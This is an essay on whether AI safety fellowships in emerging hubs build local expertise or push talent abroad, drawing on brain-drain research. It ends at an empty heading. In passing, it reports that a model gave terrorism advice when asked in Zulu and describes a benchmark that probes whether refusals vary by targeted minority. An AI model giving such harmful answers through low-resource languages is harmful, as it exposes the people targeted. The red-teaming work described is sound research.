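# Whether Building AI Safety Talent in Emerging Hubs Creates Local Capacity or Emigration

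## How emigration can drain, enlarge or circulate a country's expertise

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence systems. Some of it is technical, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, studying how they work internally, and finding ways to keep them under human control. The rest is policy, law and advocacy. The field is small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that it had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022, based on a tally of staff at every organisation its author could find. Commenters objected that this method misses academics who do safety work without calling it that. They are probably right, so the figure is best read as a count of staff at AI safety organisations.

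AI safety jobs cluster in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. An older count in *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF* used the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Of 112 listings in AI safety and policy, 61 were in San Francisco, 16 were in London, and the other 35 were remote or elsewhere. *Are there enough opportunities for AI safety specialists?* found that 24 of 40 operations listings were in the Bay Area. Newer data point the same way, but less directly, because Weronika Zurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, sorted three years of the same board's postings by employer and skill rather than by city. Public institutions accounted for 386 of them, mostly in the United States and Britain, and the UK AI Security Institute alone accounted for 215 of those.

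Since about 2022, organisers have tried to build the AI safety field in emerging hubs such as Buenos Aires and Cape Town, outside the established centres of London and the Bay Area. They run introductory courses, residential camps, weekend research sprints and fellowships, which are paid programmes lasting weeks or months in which newcomers do research under a mentor. Condor Camp, a summer residential programme for Brazilian students, was among the best known. Good Ventures' *Condor Camp summer program for Brazilian students* lists one grant of $652,465. In a later funding appeal, Manifund's *AI Safety Camp South Africa Condor Camp*, the organisers reported three camps in Brazil and proposed a seven-day camp in South Africa.

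Condor Camp and a fellowship at ITAM, a university in Mexico City, have since wound down. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* (2026), by a Brazilian researcher, maps what remains. It identifies Buenos Aires as the region's main centre, where a community of a couple of hundred people runs courses, paper clubs and a six-month scholarship. The researcher found no university laboratory for technical safety work anywhere in Latin America, few senior people, and a pipeline that mostly still "feeds people outward".

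A more recent case is a Cape Town fellowship in cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems work with one another and with people. The three-month programme ended in April 2026. It accepted about one in a hundred applicants and had ten fellows, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. The fellows came from eight countries, including Sudan, India, Brazil and Switzerland, and most of their mentors worked at institutions in North America and Europe. The organisers put the cost at about $20,500 a fellow in their appeal for donors, Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. They hoped to build up Cape Town's own community and connect it with mentors abroad. Those aims can conflict, because a mentor abroad can also help a fellow emigrate.

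### Drain, gain and circulation

Brain drain is a fall in a place's stock of skilled people caused by emigration. Brain gain is a rise in that stock, or in what it produces, caused by the possibility of emigration. Brain circulation is movement in both directions between home and abroad, whether emigrants return or stay away and keep working with colleagues at home.

A high rate of emigration does not by itself amount to a drain. The economists Gibson and McKenzie (2011), in *Eight Questions about Brain Drain*, follow a common measure of that rate: of all the people aged 25 and over who were born in a country and have a given level of education, the share who live abroad. That share can be large while the number at home grows. Suppose N people would train for an occupation if nobody could leave. Now a foreign employer starts hiring, the prospect draws x more people into training, and a share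 p of everyone trained departs. The number left at home is (1 − p)(N + x), which is larger than N only when

x / N > p / (1 − p).

If a tenth of the people a country trains leave, it has to train 11% more to keep as many as it would have without emigration. If a fifth leave, it has to train 25% more, and if half leave, twice as many. This calculation counts only the number of people, so it understates the loss where the best are the most likely to leave.

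### From the Royal Society to the prospect of leaving

Concern about losing experts to emigration began in a rich country, Britain. Gibson and McKenzie credit the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, with coining "brain drain" for the departure of British scientists and technologists to the United States and Canada in the 1950s and 1960s. *The Royal Society and the 'brain drain'*, by the historians Gregory, Balmer and Godwin (2009), describes how concern grew slowly until the Society's 1963 report on the subject set off a very public row. The Society estimated that only 184 university staff and holders of doctorates left permanently in 1960 and 198 in 1961, according to a minister's written answer in Parliament (Hansard, 1964).

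The Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, had already objected in the Commons in March 1963 that the report counted only people leaving and that nobody had estimated how many good scientists were coming in; a tenth of the Society's own Fellows were born and educated abroad (Hansard, 1963). Two years later, the economist Harry Johnson complained that brain drain "is obviously a loaded phrase", because "drain" implies a loss that has yet to be demonstrated.

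Gibson and McKenzie trace the arguments that followed. Grubel and Scott reasoned in 1966 that if employers pay people exactly what they add to output, and their work has no side effects on others, then emigrants reduce what the country produces only by the amount they were paid, so those who remain are no worse off. Most of the later dispute is about how this reasoning fails. Skilled people may raise the output of less skilled people around them without capturing all the benefit, in which case their leaving lowers other people's pay. Bhagwati and Hamada, writing in 1974 with developing countries in mind, stressed the loss to public finances when taxpayers subsidise a student's education and the graduate then pays tax somewhere else. A philanthropist who funds a fellowship in an emerging hub can have much the same complaint about donations, but only if the money was meant to build something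 local.

Catia Batista traces the brain gain argument to the 1990s in *Brain Drain or Brain Gain?* (2025), a policy brief from LISER, a research institute in Luxembourg. The argument is that the chance of a job in a richer country makes a degree more valuable, so more young people study for one, and some of them never leave. For years this was only a theory, and the fear of brain drain it answered was largely theoretical too. Governments had been drawing up policies against emigration since the 1960s, but empirical evidence began to appear only in the 2000s.

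### How people abroad affect home

In *Brain drain or brain gain?*, a 2025 review in *Science*, Batista, Han and colleagues weighed the direct loss of the emigrant's skills against several indirect effects.

The prospect of emigrating can enlarge a country's expertise by encouraging people to train, but only because the outcome is uncertain. If emigration were guaranteed, everyone who trained for it would leave, and if it were impossible, nobody would train for it. Between these extremes, a country can end up with more programmers or nurses than it would otherwise have had, as studies of India and the Philippines suggest.

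Emigrants also send money home. Their families may spend it on schooling, which adds to the stock of skills, or on consumption and houses, which improves their lives but leaves the stock unchanged. These remittances matter a good deal in provinces with thousands of workers overseas, but they seem unlikely to matter for AI safety, where a given city may have only a handful of emigrants.

Emigrants can also help their home country through trade and investment, by financing firms, introducing exporters to buyers and bringing work back to places they know. How much they do so depends heavily on their occupation. Indian, Chinese, Israeli and Taiwanese technology workers helped start whole industries in their home countries, whereas a survey of top academic achievers from Ghana, New Zealand and three Pacific countries found that they hardly ever arranged trade deals or invested capital, wherever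 they lived. AI safety researchers probably resemble the academic achievers more than the technology workers.

Emigrants can share knowledge with their home country without moving back, through joint work and informal advice, and political and social attitudes spread in the same way. For a research field, this ought to be the most promising route. But contact does not always continue after a move. When scientists with international links left newer European Union members for other member states, cross-border collaboration fell in the countries they had left.

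Finally, some people return, with skills and contacts they could not have acquired at home. But they may lack local work experience, which can make it harder to find a job.

### What the 2025 review found

Batista and colleagues favour studies that can separate causation from correlation, including some that are still working papers. They give the example of a poor country with bad health care and many doctors abroad. The doctors' departure may have damaged the health service, the state of the health service may have driven them out, or political instability may have caused both. A correlation between emigration and poor health is consistent with all three explanations. Researchers need to know the counterfactual, which is what would have happened in the same country if the doctors had been unable to leave.

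Researchers can estimate the effects of migration using natural experiments, in which an event or rule treats similar people differently. When a lottery decides which Bangladeshis may work in Malaysia, winners and losers differ only by luck, so comparing their families later measures the effect of migration. Where there is no lottery, researchers often use difference-in-differences, which compares how outcomes changed over time for a group affected by new visa rules and for a group that was not. This works if the two groups' outcomes would otherwise have changed in parallel, an assumption nobody can check directly. Other designs compare people just above and just below a cutoff, or regions whose old industries and ties abroad expose them differently to the same shock.

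In the data they collect, between 10 and 50% of top academics, inventors, scientists, engineers and medical professionals from many poorer and smaller countries live abroad. Some groups leave at even higher rates. 91% of Ethiopian-born holders of doctorates have emigrated, as have 62% of the top 100 scorers on the Indian Institutes of Technology entrance exam. Gibson and McKenzie had earlier put the median country's rate for everyone with higher education at only 8.4%. Emigration is therefore most common among the very top performers, and a fellowship that accepts one applicant in a hundred recruits from this group. Pay explains much of this emigration, since top achievers from five countries earned $35,000 to $79,000 a year more after moving.

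Batista and colleagues conclude that opportunities to emigrate often increase the stock of skilled people in the country of origin, and that money, trade, knowledge and returning migrants add further benefits. Their review also includes clear losses. In Italy, a large rise (one standard deviation) in the emigration of young skilled people after a recession cut the creation of new firms by 4.8%. When workers from Eastern Europe gained access to the rest of the European Union's labour market, firms at home saw labour costs rise by 7% and productivity fall by 6%, though these effects faded as the firms adjusted. However, a comparison of 53 African countries found no substantial fall in the number of doctors and nurses where more of them emigrated.

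Whether emigration adds to a country's expertise or drains it depends on several conditions. Jobs abroad have to pay much better than jobs at home, but be uncertain enough that many people who train for them stay. Schools and colleges have to be able to take more students, as private nursing colleges in the Philippines quickly did. McKenzie, a co-author of the review, notes on a World Bank blog that a country whose medical schools train a fixed quota of doctors cannot respond this way. The home economy then has to employ people who did not get a visa or who came back. Ties with emigrants also help, as do conditions that let returning people start new ventures.

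Emerging AI safety hubs easily meet the first condition because Bay Area employers pay so well. They look much less likely to meet the other two. The number of experienced mentors limits how many people a fellowship can train, and Latin America has too few of them. Someone who finishes a scholarship in Buenos Aires and stays will find few local employers who need their new skills, whereas a Filipino nurse without an American visa can apply to a hospital at home.

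### From whole occupations to ten people

Even the good cases leave questions open. Batista and colleagues point out that most of the research covers large middle-income countries such as India, Mexico and the Philippines, and that much of it lumps very different skills together. A rise in the number of nurses may not be a benefit if it draws students away from subjects the country needs more. McKenzie adds that sudden policy shocks are the easiest to study but may be a poor guide to slow, predictable emigration. There is very little evidence on which policies help, because researchers have mostly measured how countries respond to changes in foreign visa rules, not what their own governments or funders could do.

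The difference in scale is even greater. The American nursing visas led more than 100,000 Filipinos to enter nursing over six years, while the oldest AI safety programmes in Latin America date from 2022 and the Cape Town fellowship had ten people. Nobody has yet measured a population of students choosing degrees in the hope of an AI safety job abroad, so the incentive that drives brain gain in the best studies may be very weak here. Small cohorts also make retention hard to estimate. If five of ten fellows stay, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying chance of staying runs from about 19% to 81%, and one senior person's decision to leave can matter more to a hub than the average. Funders can use migration research to identify which mechanisms to look for and which conditions they depend on, but not to get a retention or replacement rate for a cohort of ten.

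## Deciding what a programme is for: local work, jobs abroad or exchange between them

Suppose a fellow finishes a programme in Manila and takes a research post at the UK AI Security Institute. If the organisers wanted more people doing AI safety work anywhere, they have succeeded. If they wanted a group in Manila that could train the next cohort, they have lost one of perhaps a dozen candidates. If they wanted a working link between Manila and London, they will have to wait a year or two to see whether the fellow still supervises or writes with anyone in Manila.

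Whichever aim they choose, organisers can take credit or blame only for what they changed. Renan Araújo, who had searched for talented Brazilian students through Condor Camp, warned in 2023 that the most talented people would find opportunities abroad anyway. If seven of ten fellows who now work in London would have got there without the programme, it caused only three placements, and the home city lost only three people because of it. The more selective a fellowship is, the fewer such moves it probably causes.

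### Three stances from Latin America

The Brazilian researcher who mapped AI safety in Latin America in 2026 found people there taking three stances. Some want to fit in, which means placing Southern talent in Northern laboratories, think tanks and fellowships and contributing to global research from inside them. Others want to build parallel institutions, with their own models and computing power, because they think a country cannot shape what it does not possess. The researcher prefers a third stance, reshaping, which means adapting Northern methods to local conditions and producing findings that the North needs in turn. Brazilian modernists of the 1920s called this attitude to foreign culture *antropofagia*, or cultural cannibalism.

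LatamGPT, a language model trained on regional text and coordinated by a Chilean centre, is the clearest case of building in parallel. The researcher could find no systematic safety evaluation of it, so a project can add to a region's AI capacity while contributing almost nothing to AI safety. The best example of reshaping is MiJaBench, a test in English and Portuguese from a group at the Federal University of Goiás. The group tried to get models to comply with harmful requests aimed at different minorities and found that a model's refusals could vary sharply depending on which minority was targeted.

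These stances are about institutions and research agendas, so they match aims for people only roughly. Fitting in usually means a job abroad, though some Northern organisations hire remotely. Building in parallel requires people who work at home. Reshaping also requires people at home, but they need enough contact abroad for somebody there to use their results, so it is the closest of the three to exchange.

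### The case for jobs abroad

One argument is that people should go where their work lowers the risk from AI most, because if people lose control of an advanced system, or a terrorist uses one to design a pathogen, the harm will reach Nairobi and São Paulo wherever the safety researchers lived. A few companies decide how to train and release the strongest models, and they own the computing power and employ many of the best mentors. Even the Brazilian researcher, who does not favour fitting in, accepts that Latin American countries have little leverage over any of this. A commenter who had examined the options for early-career people in Chile argued that most of the strongest opportunities are in the United States, China, Britain or the European Union, and that people who prefer local projects seldom have a strong case for their impact.

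*1.9 FTE for 9 months to pilot a training program in Manila* is a funding request from WhiteBox Research, a Manila non-profit, to teach interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. Araújo gave the founders $12,000 in 2023 but worried that money spent on talent around existing hubs might go further. Another commenter, Gaurav Yadav, wondered whether people would gain more from visiting Berkeley. The founders replied that many potential researchers in Southeast Asia would find Berkeley too expensive or too hard to reach. That is a good reason to train people in Manila, but it doesn't settle where they should work afterwards.

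Araújo argued that the field had tried too few programmes outside the main hubs to know how well they worked, so the information alone justified the grant. That was reasonable in 2023, but it becomes less so with each cohort if nobody publishes what its participants went on to do.

Fellows also have their own interests. The 2025 review in *Science* found that skilled emigrants gain more from migration than anyone else, often more than doubling their incomes.

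### The case for local work

Most governments will never supervise a leading AI developer, but all must decide how banks, hospitals and police use the systems they import. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) urged the new Africa AI Council to convene a working group of African experts already in the field, then create a permanent task force. The aim was for governments to rely less on foreign expertise. The council can do this only if such experts exist and know how its member states work.

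AI Safety Diliman, a student-led group at the University of the Philippines, makes a similar argument in the announcement of its *Intro to AI Safety Talk*. It says that most safety work concerns the companies that build the strongest models, and that nobody has systematically worked out which risks matter most to a country that imports those models. According to the Manila Bulletin's *Philippine researchers push for contextual AI governance at AI Safety Diliman* (2026), one of the group's projects brings outsourcing workers together to discuss how AI changes their productivity targets and monitoring, and another is about how to turn safety principles into enforceable law. The outsourcing project is closer to labour policy than to preventing catastrophe, so a funder with a narrow definition of AI safety might not count it.

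Safeguards are also weaker in many local languages. Wiaterek and colleagues note that users can more easily get harmful answers in languages with little training data, and that GPT-4, now an old model, gave advice on committing terrorism when asked in Zulu. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) describes a discussion whose participants wanted tests in more than 25 African languages. The need for such tests is a better argument for training Zulu speakers than for keeping them at home, since they can also test models from London.

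Knowledge of how people use AI in a particular place is harder to take abroad. In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) argue that developers' tests can miss how failures spread where infrastructure is fragile and systems depend on one another. They also set a lower threshold for critical harm, a loss of 5% of a country's GDP. That is $5 billion for a $100 billion economy, whereas Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks refer to hundreds of billions. But on misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, they conclude that African conditions are more likely to expose failures common to all places than to create new kinds. The case for keeping people at home is therefore strong for policy and for studying deployment, but much weaker for basic research on misalignment.

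Legitimacy is another reason to favour local work. American philanthropists with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, pay for nearly every AI safety programme in Latin America. According to the Brazilian researcher, local institutions are wary of looking like appendages of someone else's agenda, and a programme whose best graduates all moved to California would probably confirm their suspicion. The case for local work is weak on employment, however, because few institutions in the region could hire these people.

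### The case for exchange

Exchange is meant to give people access to mentors and computing power abroad without giving up work at home. Some people already manage this. According to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*, Abungu, a co-author of both African papers, coordinates the ILINA Program, a research programme for young Africans that has roots in Nairobi, while studying for a doctorate at Cambridge. He also has a lectureship at a Nairobi law school, according to *Cecil Abungu* from CSER, a Cambridge research centre. Kyle Reynoso designed WhiteBox's curriculum in Manila, went on to a fellowship at Pivotal Research in London, and spoke at AI Safety Diliman's online talk. Araújo now works for IAPS, an American think tank, and his grant to WhiteBox brought experience from Brazil to the Philippines.

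An organiser can also design a programme around exchange. SASH's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship applications open* describes a three-month fellowship, scheduled for September to December 2026, with mentors from Oxford, Tsinghua and Fudan, among others. The fellowship offers each project up to $30,000 of computing, so fellows can run serious experiments without joining an American laboratory.

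Exchange is easy to claim. An organiser whose graduates had all moved abroad could still call them a network, even if the only contact was one video call a year with a former colleague. Contact can also fade after a move, as it did among scientists from newer European Union members. An organiser who chooses exchange therefore needs to say in advance how much joint work would be enough.

### Whether a programme may ask people to stay

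An organiser who settles on local work still has to decide how hard to press people to stay. Philosophers have mostly argued about a stronger measure, state restrictions on emigration. In *Debating Brain Drain* (2015), Gillian Brock argues that a poor but legitimate state that has invested in its citizens may require skilled people to serve for a short period before they leave, or to pay some tax afterwards, if they know the terms in advance. Michael Blake replies that a state may not hold people in place in order to use their skills. Blake does not deny the harm, and in *Ethics, Politics, and Emigration* calls brain drain a moral tragedy with no remedy that is both effective and permissible.

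Carens, in *Expanding the Brain Drain Debate*, finds no important difference of principle between them. Both accept that people can bind themselves by contract to stay for a time, if they agree under fair conditions. Carens would rather discuss what rich states should do to prevent harmful brain drain, and what skilled people owe the communities that raised them. In AI safety, a single philanthropic funder can be in the rich state's position. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has been the main funder of Latin American programmes and has also paid for MATS, a research fellowship in Berkeley and London that recruits worldwide. If emigration from an emerging hub does harm, such a funder is partly responsible and well placed to reduce that harm.

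The economist Michael Clemens rejects the idea that a country loses something it owned when skilled workers leave. Open Borders, which campaigns for free migration, quotes the title of a Clemens essay on African health workers, "What Is Not Owned Cannot Be Stolen", in *Brain drain* and adds that people belong to themselves, not to the state where they were born. In *Why It's Time to Drop the 'Brain Drain' Refrain* (2015), a post for the Center for Global Development, Clemens argues that proposals to block skilled workers from leaving rest on "unexamined moralism". He counts Paul Collier's strict quotas on immigration from some poor countries among them.

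Clemens also argues, in *From Root Causes to Shared Gains* (December 2025), that skilled emigration can bring net long-term economic gains to the countries people leave. The moral argument applies to a fellowship of ten people as well as to a national health service, but the economic one applies poorly to emerging hubs, which probably lack most of the conditions that produce such gains. *Should a Cosmopolitan Worry about the "Brain Drain"?* (2006) favours freer migration but still argues that skilled emigration harms the long-run development of institutions, and that restricting migration is the wrong response. Both points fit emerging hubs fairly well.

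A fellowship cannot prevent people from emigrating, but it can choose applicants who already want to work locally, state that preference before they apply, and pay for local work afterwards. An organiser who withheld a reference or kept quiet about a vacancy in London would be using power over a young person's career to keep them in the country, and Clemens's objection applies in full to that. Brock's argument would do little to justify this, since it rests on what citizens owe the state that brought them up, and that obligation does not extend to a charity with foreign donors.

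### Aims and targets in Manila and Nairobi

Programmes often measure something other than their stated aim. In 2023 WhiteBox's founders wanted a thriving hub in Southeast Asia that would complement London and the Bay Area. Their target was to have three people capable of serious interpretability research by the end of the grant, and they gave a place at MATS as an example of reaching that standard. By spring 2024 one target was for a fellow to win a place they would not otherwise have got on a full-time fellowship such as MATS.

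In a later appeal that year, WhiteBox Research widened this target to any safety research fellowship, role or grant that took up at least half of a person's working time. The founders put the chance of meeting it by December at 52%, then raised that to 75% after Apart Research, which runs weekend research sprints, invited five fellows into its research programme. Their other targets covered research problems solved, weekly study hours, course completion and how strongly fellows would recommend the course. None covered where fellows were living or working a year later. Among the ways the project might fail, the founders listed not getting the best fellows into a further programme within three or four months, but not those fellows leaving Manila.

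This mismatch is less damaging than it looks, because people can do some of these fellowships from home, so a fellow could meet the target without leaving. Admission elsewhere also gives a young team without a track record an easy outside check on quality, which it needs. But the founders would score a remote project and a permanent move to Berkeley the same, so they could not tell from the score whether their community was growing. A newer donation page describes WhiteBox Research as developing more researchers "in Asia". That description covers a wider region and no longer mentions a hub, although one line is weak evidence of a change of plan.

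In its call for applicants, the ILINA Program (2024) offered fellows $3,500 and cited alumni who had gone on to the GovAI fellowship, the AI Futures Fellowship and a training programme on animal advocacy in Africa. Of these, only GovAI, a British institute for AI governance, is in an established centre. The AI Futures Fellowship was at ITAM in Mexico City. In a 2026 appeal for donations, the ILINA Program put more emphasis on prestige. It cited Africans it had helped to "join top fellowships and work at leading AI governance organizations", and asked for money to raise its stipend to $12,000, in line with similar fellowships elsewhere.

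ILINA's research questions have meanwhile become more focused on Africa. ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* invited work on how governments in the Global South could influence the course of AI development. Three of the seven areas in ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)*, the list for 2026, deal directly with African or other poorer countries, including policy advice for African governments and the local effects of European AI law. Someone could study the other four, such as protection for whistleblowers, at any law school. ILINA still offers careers at leading organisations as proof of success. That fits with the African focus if the aim is for Africans to shape AI safety from wherever they live, but it may not if the aim is a research community in Nairobi. The 2026 fellowship is remote, with occasional meetings in person, according to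 a listing called *Junior Research Fellowship*.

Other groups are more open about wanting to connect people with work outside their region. AI Safety Hub Nigeria says it is building a "pipeline into global AI safety". LANAIS, a Latin American network, argues for a local focus but also lists support for career pipelines among its goals.

### Drift from safety into capabilities work

An alumnus can move abroad, join a famous AI company and help make its models more powerful. In 2023 Araújo reported recently meeting people who had been convinced by safety arguments, had emigrated from poorer countries to take fellowships, and ended up doing this capabilities research. At one conference, at least three other people told Araújo they wanted to work on "AI apps". These are one well-connected observer's anecdotes, with no count of how many fellows stayed in safety, but they made Araújo take the possible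 harm of field-building more seriously.

Araújo also gave reasons for doubt. The boundary between safety and capabilities research is often unclear, since work on interpretability or on making models follow instructions can also improve a commercial product. When funding WhiteBox later that year, Araújo added that AI was already so mainstream that a course in Manila would probably send few people into capabilities who would not have gone anyway. That argument is stronger now that AI is far better known. By the same reasoning, a programme can take less credit for its safety placements, because some of those fellows would have heard of AI safety anyway.

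There is little later evidence on drift into capabilities work. In both 2023 and 2024, WhiteBox's founders called drift a small risk and said they would not support anyone seeking a capabilities job at a leading laboratory. That rule can influence fellows only while they still need the organisers' help, and the founders did not report what alumni were doing years later. Drift is a failure whether a programme aims at local work, jobs abroad or exchange, but programmes that place people abroad are the most exposed to it because the same companies hire for both safety and capabilities work. An organiser who measured success by jobs at leading AI companies would count drift as a success.

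An organiser could check the following outcomes two years after a cohort ends.

| Aim | Outcome that would count as success |
|---|---|
| Jobs abroad | Fellows hold jobs abroad whose duties are safety work, and similar applicants whom the programme turned down mostly do not |
| Local work | Fellows do safety work in the home city or country for an employer that does not depend on the programme's grant, and some of them supervise newcomers |
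| Exchange | Fellows abroad and colleagues at home have finished joint papers, supervised projects or policy advice in each of the two years |

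## Choosing participants: who leaves and who comes back

Once organisers have settled on an aim, their choice of participants partly determines how many will emigrate, whatever the course teaches. Emigration rates differ a great deal even among talented people from the same country. The most detailed evidence comes from an entrance exam in India.

### Emigration by exam rank

The Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) are public engineering colleges that admit undergraduates solely on their score in a national exam. In 2010, about 450,000 people sat it for fewer than 10,000 places. A programmer later copied the results from the web and released them, including names, scores and the college each person was due to attend. *Top Talent, Elite Colleges, and Migration* (Choudhury, Ganguli and Gaulé, 2023) follows the 2,470 highest scorers in the exam's general category. A team searched LinkedIn,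 alumni yearbooks and similar sources to see where each of them had gone by 2018. Because the study starts from teenagers, it includes those who never left or never became prominent, whereas studies of skilled emigrants often start from people who have already succeeded.

Nine of the top ten scorers had emigrated, as had 62% of the top 100 and 36% of the top 1,000. Without the top 100, the rate for the top 1,000 is about 33%, and it is about the same for the rest of the sample, down to roughly rank 3,000. So emigration stays at about a third for most of these very able people and rises steeply only within the top hundred or so.

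These rates include anyone who had left India after graduating, so they don't measure permanent loss. Nearly three quarters of the emigrants had left for a master's degree or a doctorate. Most of the sample were about 26 in 2018, so some emigrants will have returned since and other people will have left. The researchers found no career history for about a tenth of the sample and assumed those people had stayed, which probably makes the rates slightly too low.

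Emigration also varies by subject. Among students with the same exam score, computer scientists were 12 percentage points more likely to leave for a job abroad than students of miscellaneous subjects, and physicists were 13 points more likely to leave for graduate school. Technical AI safety programmes recruit heavily from both subjects, so their participants would emigrate at high rates even if the programmes ignored exam results.

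### What a famous name adds

Nearly all the top scorers go to the five oldest and most prestigious IITs, so their high emigration rate could be due to the students themselves or to the colleges. Choudhury and colleagues separated the two by comparing people with identical scores. Candidates choose a college and a subject together, in order of score, so two people with the same score have the same options. One may take computer science at a less famous college while the other takes a less popular subject at IIT Bombay.

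In these comparisons, 31% of students at other colleges emigrated, and attending a top-five IIT added 4.2 percentage points, though this estimate is only marginally significant. The effect on leaving for a doctorate is clearer. The rate was 4.2% among students at other colleges, and attending a top-five IIT added 5.3 points, more than doubling it. Attending one made no detectable difference to leaving for a job or a master's degree.

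People with equal scores may have different plans. Someone who already wants an American doctorate may pick the famous college for that reason, while someone with an ailing parent may pick a college nearby and stay in India afterwards. Both would make the college's effect look larger than it is. When the researchers left out everyone who studied within 200 km of home, only the effect on doctorates remained statistically significant.

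Another test came in June 2012, when the engineering college at Banaras Hindu University became an IIT, changing its name but not its staff or curriculum. The change had been discussed on and off for decades, and students already there had enrolled without knowing when it would come. Before it, 14.1% of graduates left for graduate school abroad within five years. Among 2013 to 2015 graduates, the rate was 5.4 percentage points higher, after adjusting for an existing upward trend. Other changes around 2013 could have contributed, but a rough comparison with two colleges that kept their names also suggested an increase.

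A selective fellowship probably works as a similar signal, since employers abroad can infer that someone has already compared the person with many other applicants. If so, more of a programme's alumni will leave as it becomes better known abroad, even if its applicants and teaching stay the same. ILINA's recent emphasis on places at top fellowships may have this side effect.

Alumni may also influence where later graduates go. Among 39 IIT graduates who went on to leading American computer science departments, each additional professor from a student's own IIT raised the likelihood of enrolling in that department by about 30%, while professors from other IITs made no difference. The sample is small, and a long relationship between a department and one college could also explain the result. But if the pattern holds for fellowships, the first few alumni to settle in London or Berkeley will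 make it easier for later ones to follow.

The college's name added about 5 points to the emigration rate, whereas the rate among the top 100 scorers was nearly 30 points higher than among those ranked below them. Some of that gap must come from ambition and opportunity as well as ability, because ranks weren't random. Even so, a programme's choice of participants probably affects emigration more than its prestige does.

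### How much of the pay gap depends on place

Software developers in the United States earned about eleven times as much as those in India in the 2000s. That gap doesn't show how much a given Indian developer would gain by moving, because the people who move may be better at the job. Clemens (2012), in *The Effect of International Migration on Productivity*, used a visa lottery to avoid this problem. In the spring of 2007 and 2008, applications for the H-1B, the main American temporary visa for skilled workers, exceeded the yearly cap within days, so the government drew lots. Clemens obtained the personnel records of a large Indian software firm that had entered 14,799 employees in the two lotteries. Winners and losers were alike in age, education and seniority and worked on the same teams for the same clients.

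When Clemens observed the workers in June 2009, two years after the 2007 lottery, winners earned on average $12,641 more than losers. But many winners were not abroad, and some losers were. Winning had raised the chance of working abroad by only about 22 percentage points, because losers were less likely to be in the United States but more likely to be working for the firm in other foreign countries. Dividing the earnings gap by this difference gives about $58,000 a year as the effect of actually working abroad. That is roughly a sixfold rise at market exchange rates, or between 2 and 2.5 times after adjusting for prices. The firm's clients also paid about $75,000 more a year to have a worker on site, so they evidently thought the same person was worth more there.

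Location accounts for about three quarters of the raw pay gap between the two countries. In *Why Do Programmers Earn More in Houston Than Hyderabad?* (2013), Clemens concluded more cautiously that differences in technology, in how easily the product can be traded and in workers' skills together explain much less than half of the gap.

Programmers kept very little of this gain when they returned to India. Two years after the lottery, winners working in India earned only 3.2% more than losers there, although the firm estimated that over 90% of those winners had already worked abroad. A returning programmer therefore needed some reason other than pay to be in India.

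For every ten workers whom losing the lottery kept out of the United States, about three were in another foreign country two years later. Highly mobile people may well move to a different country if one route closes.

Clemens stresses that the results come from a single firm. About 14% of the workers had left the firm by June 2009, and their pay and location are unknown, though the estimates hardly changed under different assumptions about where they had gone. The size of the effect may differ for AI safety, where many employers are non-profits and some hire remotely, but its direction is unlikely to.

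### What distinguishes leavers from stayers

If almost everyone with these skills could multiply their pay by moving, pay does little to predict which of them will move. To study who leaves and who returns, Gibson and McKenzie (2011), in *The microeconomic determinants of emigration and return migration*, surveyed former top school students from Tonga, Papua New Guinea and New Zealand, tracing them wherever they now lived. The estimated income gains from leaving were very large, yet not everyone left and many came back.

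The decision to leave was most strongly associated with attitudes to risk, patience and choice of subjects at secondary school. It was not strongly linked to how much more people could earn abroad or whether they could afford to go. People returned mainly for family and lifestyle reasons, and differences in income between countries mattered much less.

This is compatible with Clemens's result, because higher pay abroad can keep emigration high across a whole group while poorly predicting which members will leave. Pay is also not the only attraction of the United States. Batista and colleagues note that two thirds of software engineering graduates from top Canadian universities live abroad, even though Canada is a rich country.

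The Pacific survey is a limited guide for Nairobi or Manila. New Zealanders can live and work in Australia more or less freely, a choice that a Kenyan graduate lacks. The findings are also correlations, and people who are patient and comfortable with risk may differ from stayers in other ways that the survey did not measure. Still, the findings suggest that organisers trying to predict who will return should pay more attention to family and preferred way of life than to salary expectations.

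### Where AI researchers study and work now

The Indian exam takers made their choices under the visa rules and job markets of the 2010s, but there are newer data on AI researchers. The think tank MacroPolo tracked where authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, had studied and worked. In the 2022 edition of its tracker, 46% of these researchers worked in the United States and 27% in China. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Damien Ma and Binyi Yang's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Carnegie Endowment, September 2026) continues the series with authors from the 2025 conference. Of these, 41% work in China and 34% in the United States.

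Ma and Yang assign each researcher to the country of their first degree. By this measure, 57% of the group come from China and only 13% from the United States, which implies that about two thirds of those working in America took their first degree elsewhere. The United States kept 89% of its own graduates, South Korea 77%, China 69% and Europe 60%. China's rate had risen 12 points in three years, from 57% in 2022, which Ma and Yang attribute to plentiful AI jobs at home and tighter American visa rules for Chinese graduate students. Emigration rates for the same kind of talent can therefore change quickly, so an organiser should not treat the Indian figures from 2018 as fixed.

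India appears to be losing ground. Its share of these top researchers fell by 2 points, and none of its institutions made the ranking of leading ones in 2022 or 2025. Indians' share of the talent working in the United States also fell, which could mean that fewer are going there or only that the whole group has grown. Jagran's *AI टैलेंट की जंग* (November 2026), a Hindi newspaper article on the same study, describes India as producing few leading AI researchers and losing the best of them to the United States.

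Stan (2026) explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that researchers had entered their own career histories on OpenReview, the platform NeurIPS uses for submissions. Ma and Yang could trace about 40% of the 25,677 authors, while earlier editions used a much smaller random sample, so some of the change since 2022 may come from the method. A conference count also misses people at companies that publish little, which probably understates the American share. Unlike the exam study, it starts with people who have already succeeded, so a graduate who stayed in India and went into banking does not appear in it.

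### Top scorers or people with reasons to stay

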